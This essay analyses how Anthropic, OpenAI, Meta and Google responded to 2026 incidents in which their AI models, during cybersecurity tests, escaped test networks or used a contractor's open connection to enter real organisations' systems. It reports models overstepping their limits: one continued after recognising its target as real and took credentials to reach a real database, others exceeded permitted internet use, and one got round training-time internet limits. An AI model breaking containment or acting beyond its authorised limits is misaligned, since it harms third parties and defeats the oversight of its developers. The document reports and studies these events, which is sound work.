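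The discovery followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken out of one of its own test networks and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic started to search its own records. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

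| Developer | Organisations entered | How the developer found out | Its first public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | Searched its own records from 23 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 1 | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | 1 | Irregular told it | 5 August, after a press report the same day |
| Google | 3 | Irregular told it at the end of July | 18 September, after a press report |

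Irregular had no part in two other incidents that summer, the Hugging Face breach and one at the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given models internet access to make a test realistic. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models from two developers had gone beyond what the institute allowed.

Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, separated the Hugging Face breach from the incidents connected with Irregular, but the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) counted it among them. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warned against treating a contractor's open connection as the same kind of failure as models breaking out of a sealed network. The distinction matters because OpenAI could share the blame with the other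 developers for only one of its two failures.

### How the companies compared themselves with one another

Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report on Hugging Face, then explained how its own case differed. Anthropic said it had found the breaches itself, its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real. It thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

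OpenAI called its case involving Irregular a misconfiguration and added that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other developers. Meta relied most on comparison with other developers. Its spokesman, quoted by Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, blamed Irregular by name and said the model had acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies".

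Google stressed a difference from its rivals. In Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Google's vice-president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, says that the model stopped in all three cases, and the newspaper adds that some rivals' models had not. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google also denied that the model was misaligned (that it had aims its developer did not intend).

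Meta's statement is what we would expect from a company hoping to share the blame. Anthropic and Google wanted to look better than their peers, like a chief executive whose company has beaten its industry in a bad year. But companies choose such statements after they fail, so we can't tell from them why the companies hired Irregular.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, and argues that the incidents reveal nothing notable about any particular model. This doesn't quite match Anthropic's account of three incidents in three different scenarios, all of which had the open connection. Irregular has an interest in counting one mistake instead of several, as do customers who want their breach seen as part of someone else's.

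### A common supplier, a common choice or common behaviour

A shared supplier, Irregular, best explains why four developers had the same kind of breach at about the same time. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reported that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the incidents on human error and time pressure. Irregular had not set up the isolation as intended. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, and if developers' release dates set that deadline, the developers share responsibility for the pressure.

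The models' behaviour explains what happened once the connection was open. A weaker model might never have got into a real company. In the test at the AI Security Institute, models also overstepped their limits without a contractor's mistake, although the institute had not told them clearly how they could use the internet. OpenAI reported that two of the 19 events there involved its model and the rest involved another developer's.

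But the models did not all behave alike. One of Anthropic's older models continued after recognising that its target was real. A newer one correctly suspected that it was on the internet but then convinced itself otherwise, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It reviewed every run in which its models could have reached the internet, and all the breaches it reported in July involved the contractor Irregular. If common behaviour were the main explanation, the same models should also have entered real companies from other contractors' sealed tests.

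The developers also made the same choice in relying on Irregular's connection being closed. Occasionally reading the test records would probably not have revealed the problem. There were six breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 records at random would have had roughly a 4 per cent chance of seeing one. Testing the connection beforehand would have been much more effective, and Anthropic wrote that both companies could have done this.

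Developers that share a contractor are more likely to be breached at the same time, though no single developer is more likely to be breached. Suppose each contractor has a 10 per cent chance of leaving a connection open. If four developers use four different contractors, all four have an open connection only once in 10,000 cases, and a developer that has one is the only one affected 73 per cent of the time. If they share a contractor, all four have an open connection 10 per cent of the time, and no developer is ever the only one affected. A safety lead who wanted other developers to fail when hers did would choose the shared contractor, though her own developer would be no safer.

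Developers also have ordinary reasons to share a contractor. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian report, describes Irregular as one of few specialised suppliers, with about 35 employees. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* puts its staff at roughly 45. A developer could also take another's contract with Irregular as evidence of quality, as the later buyers did with the flour mills. Sharing a contractor even has an advantage when something goes wrong, since Anthropic's search uncovered a fault that affected its rivals.

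Evidence of reputational herding would be a record showing that a safety lead doubted Irregular, or preferred another tester, but hired Irregular because its other customers made the choice easy to defend. If later customers merely asked Irregular for less proof than the first customer did, that would look more like an information cascade.

OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with Irregular after the breaches. They may have trusted the repairs and had few alternatives, or neither may have wanted to be the only developer to change contractor and then suffer another breach. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with testers on isolation and monitoring, and Anthropic promised to check its suppliers more rigorously. If they do so, they will have learned from the failure while keeping the contractor.

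### Whether the later disclosures drew milder criticism

If companies can share blame, critics should judge the fourth developer less harshly than the first. Some of the coverage fits this prediction. At the start of August, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quoted Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. Martin said many in his field would find Anthropic's mistake "sloppy", and he thought an ordinary cybersecurity company could face lawsuits and possibly regulators over something similar. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that both Anthropic and OpenAI pause development.

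By September, some writers no longer saw the incidents as cases of a company losing control of its model. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, thought the details of Google's case pointed to human error. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that a single badly configured test environment raises questions about how companies manage suppliers, while four independent failures would have raised questions about what models can do.

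The facts in Google's case were also milder, which makes the comparison difficult. Google said its model had stopped in every case and done no harm, whereas one of Anthropic's had taken credentials and reached a database of real records. Critics in September also knew that the same contractor was behind all four developers' cases, which was not yet public when Anthropic reported its breaches in July. An evaluator can reasonably go easier on Google because a shared contractor caused the breach. He would be making the board's mistake in the chemical example only if he also excused Google for something within its control, such as failing to check the connection.

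Google faced one new criticism, in the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), for keeping the matter quiet for months. Google had known for only about seven weeks, but its silence had become easier to criticise once three rivals had spoken.

Officials gave the most scrutiny to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a failure for which OpenAI could not share the blame with its peers. In August, The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reported that a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach. In September, senators from both parties sent the company questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). This fits the theory of reputational herding, but the breach was also more alarming because OpenAI's models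 had defeated the barrier themselves.

A shared failure also doesn't always reduce the total blame. Some lawmakers treated the incidents as an industry problem. StartupCafe reports that members of both parties introduced a bill to require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, and that one of its authors cited the recent breaches. Each developer may have drawn less criticism than it would have alone, but all of them faced a greater chance of new rules.

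A small experiment could separate the effect of knowing that other developers failed too from the effect of the breach itself. Researchers could give all participants the same account of a breach, tell half of them that three other developers had had the same accident, and ask everyone how competent the company seems. If the half who knew about the other accidents rated the company higher, the researchers could then tell participants whether the developers had used the same contractor, to find out how much of the difference depends on a known common cause.

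### Who disclosed, and when

In Rajan's theory, bankers admit losses once other banks are admitting theirs. OpenAI and Meta spoke publicly within a week of Anthropic, which fits his theory. But they had only recently heard from Irregular, so they may have published once they had the facts. Meta also spoke the same day the news site The Information reported Meta's breach.

The TechRadar opinion article *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* attributes the cluster of disclosures to developers who wanted to go public before they were caught hiding a similar incident. That is plausible for Anthropic, which began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement. But Anthropic may equally have learned from OpenAI that such breaches could happen and looked for its own. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything before Anthropic found the breaches, so if it had wanted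 only to avoid embarrassment, it could have told them privately and published nothing.

Google told the three affected companies but made no announcement, even after three rivals had made disclosure safer. It said the incidents did not require a public statement because the model had done no damage. It could also have judged that silence would hurt its reputation less than disclosing, even after its rivals. A rule about which incidents to publish would support Google's explanation if Google had written it before July and applied it to earlier cases.

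### August: pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. Nobody outside the company knew about the breaches yet, so it acted on private evidence. A rival's failure had prompted Anthropic to look for evidence of its own, whereas a herding manager would have relied on the rival's behaviour instead.

Anthropic's next steps are harder to interpret. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. By then, its breaches and the AI Security Institute's report on its model Mythos 5 were public.

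OpenAI also paused work. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August the company stopped internal work on the model that did not meet its new controls. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. The paused part was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI dates the restart of its largest planned run to 28 August.

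OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both held back some training in the same month. Both companies' models had just entered real organisations' systems, so the same evidence could have led them to the same decision without any copying. Or, after weeks of bad publicity and Sanders's demand for a pause, OpenAI's leaders may have given critics what they were asking for, like the manager in Brandenburger and Polak's model.

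Someone inside the company could distinguish these explanations by how the pause ended. If OpenAI had decided beforehand which tests its new safeguards had to pass, and restarted training when they passed, it was probably acting on the evidence. If nobody had set a condition and training resumed once press coverage had faded, embarrassment is the better explanation. In its July announcement, OpenAI also mentioned regular briefings for its Safety and Security Committee on the controls. Evaluators who receive such briefings can judge a pause on its reasons, so a safety lead who recommended one would have had less need for a rival's example.

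### September: pledges, a doubter and a shelved model

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to coordinate on the speed of AI development. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

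Altman's speed does not show that he copied Amodei against his better judgement. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining what its agents had done, and may already have wanted outside evaluators. It may also have found them easier to accept once a rival had promised to do the same, because neither company would be the only one exposing its work. A reputational explanation requires some sign that OpenAI's own safety leads thought the arrangement was poor. Any OpenAI plans for embedded evaluators from before 12 September would count against that explanation.

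The pledges could weaken the incentive to herd, because outside evaluators would see some of the evidence safety leads act on. A safety lead whose unusual test failed could then point to someone who knew why she had chosen it. But if the same evaluators worked at every developer, the evaluators' mistakes would affect all of them. Bloomberg quotes an investor who describes Irregular as a firm that embeds itself inside AI developers and has "unprecedented access" to them.

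Three days after Amodei's essay, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he pointed out that Meta had held back a model on its own. He may believe that each developer can judge when to wait, and the delay suggests that Meta sometimes does. He may also have commercial reasons to oppose a general slowdown, or hope to look independent. The delay would be good evidence for his argument if Meta published the test results that led it to start and end the delay.

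Later that month OpenAI paused much more of its work, stopping both training of its most capable models and other uses in which they operate tools. Two news agencies gave different causes. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the pause to 20 September, when a model in training got round limits on its internet access. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connected it with incidents over the summer that OpenAI had disclosed only hours earlier.

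If the first account is right, OpenAI responded within days to something only it had seen, while the second suggests that it waited until the public knew. Both could be partly true, because a company may discover a problem on Sunday and decide how strongly to react when it has to explain itself on Friday. The date and reasons in the internal order to stop would settle much of this.

AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a newsletter sceptical of the alarm about AI, notes that OpenAI's commercial products continued to run during the pause. It also quotes Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI executive, who said the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot and take ourselves far off the frontier". The remark concerns competition, and implies that the length of OpenAI's pause depends partly on how quickly its rivals advance. It gives little evidence of whether anyone feared looking foolish for pausing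 alone.

On 28 September, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer apparently acting alone on private evidence. The public had never used the model, and a herding developer could easily have released a new model as its rivals were doing.

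Embarrassment may still have influenced the decision. After the summer's incidents, another failure would have looked much worse for OpenAI than the same failure a year earlier, so its leaders may have rejected evidence they would once have accepted. Earlier models' test results could help check this. If OpenAI released a model with similar results before July, its leaders were probably responding to the greater blame they expected and not to worse evidence. Stricter standards adopted after a scandal could still be better, and adopting them would be the opposite of copying peers.

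The next day, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement.

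The six signatures on the accord provide little evidence of what each signatory believed. A company may have signed because it already favoured outside audits, because refusing the president in public would have harmed it, or because a common standard would let it say after an accident that it had followed what the whole industry agreed. The last motive is closest to sharing the blame. Zuckerberg could sign without contradicting himself, because the accord does not require a slowdown.

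The companies' later conduct will be better evidence of their motives than their signatures. A company that wanted an outside auditor for its own reasons would probably give the auditor access to the tests it worries about most, even if its rivals offer only paperwork. A company that signed to protect itself has no reason to do more than its rivals, and may do less as soon as they cut back.
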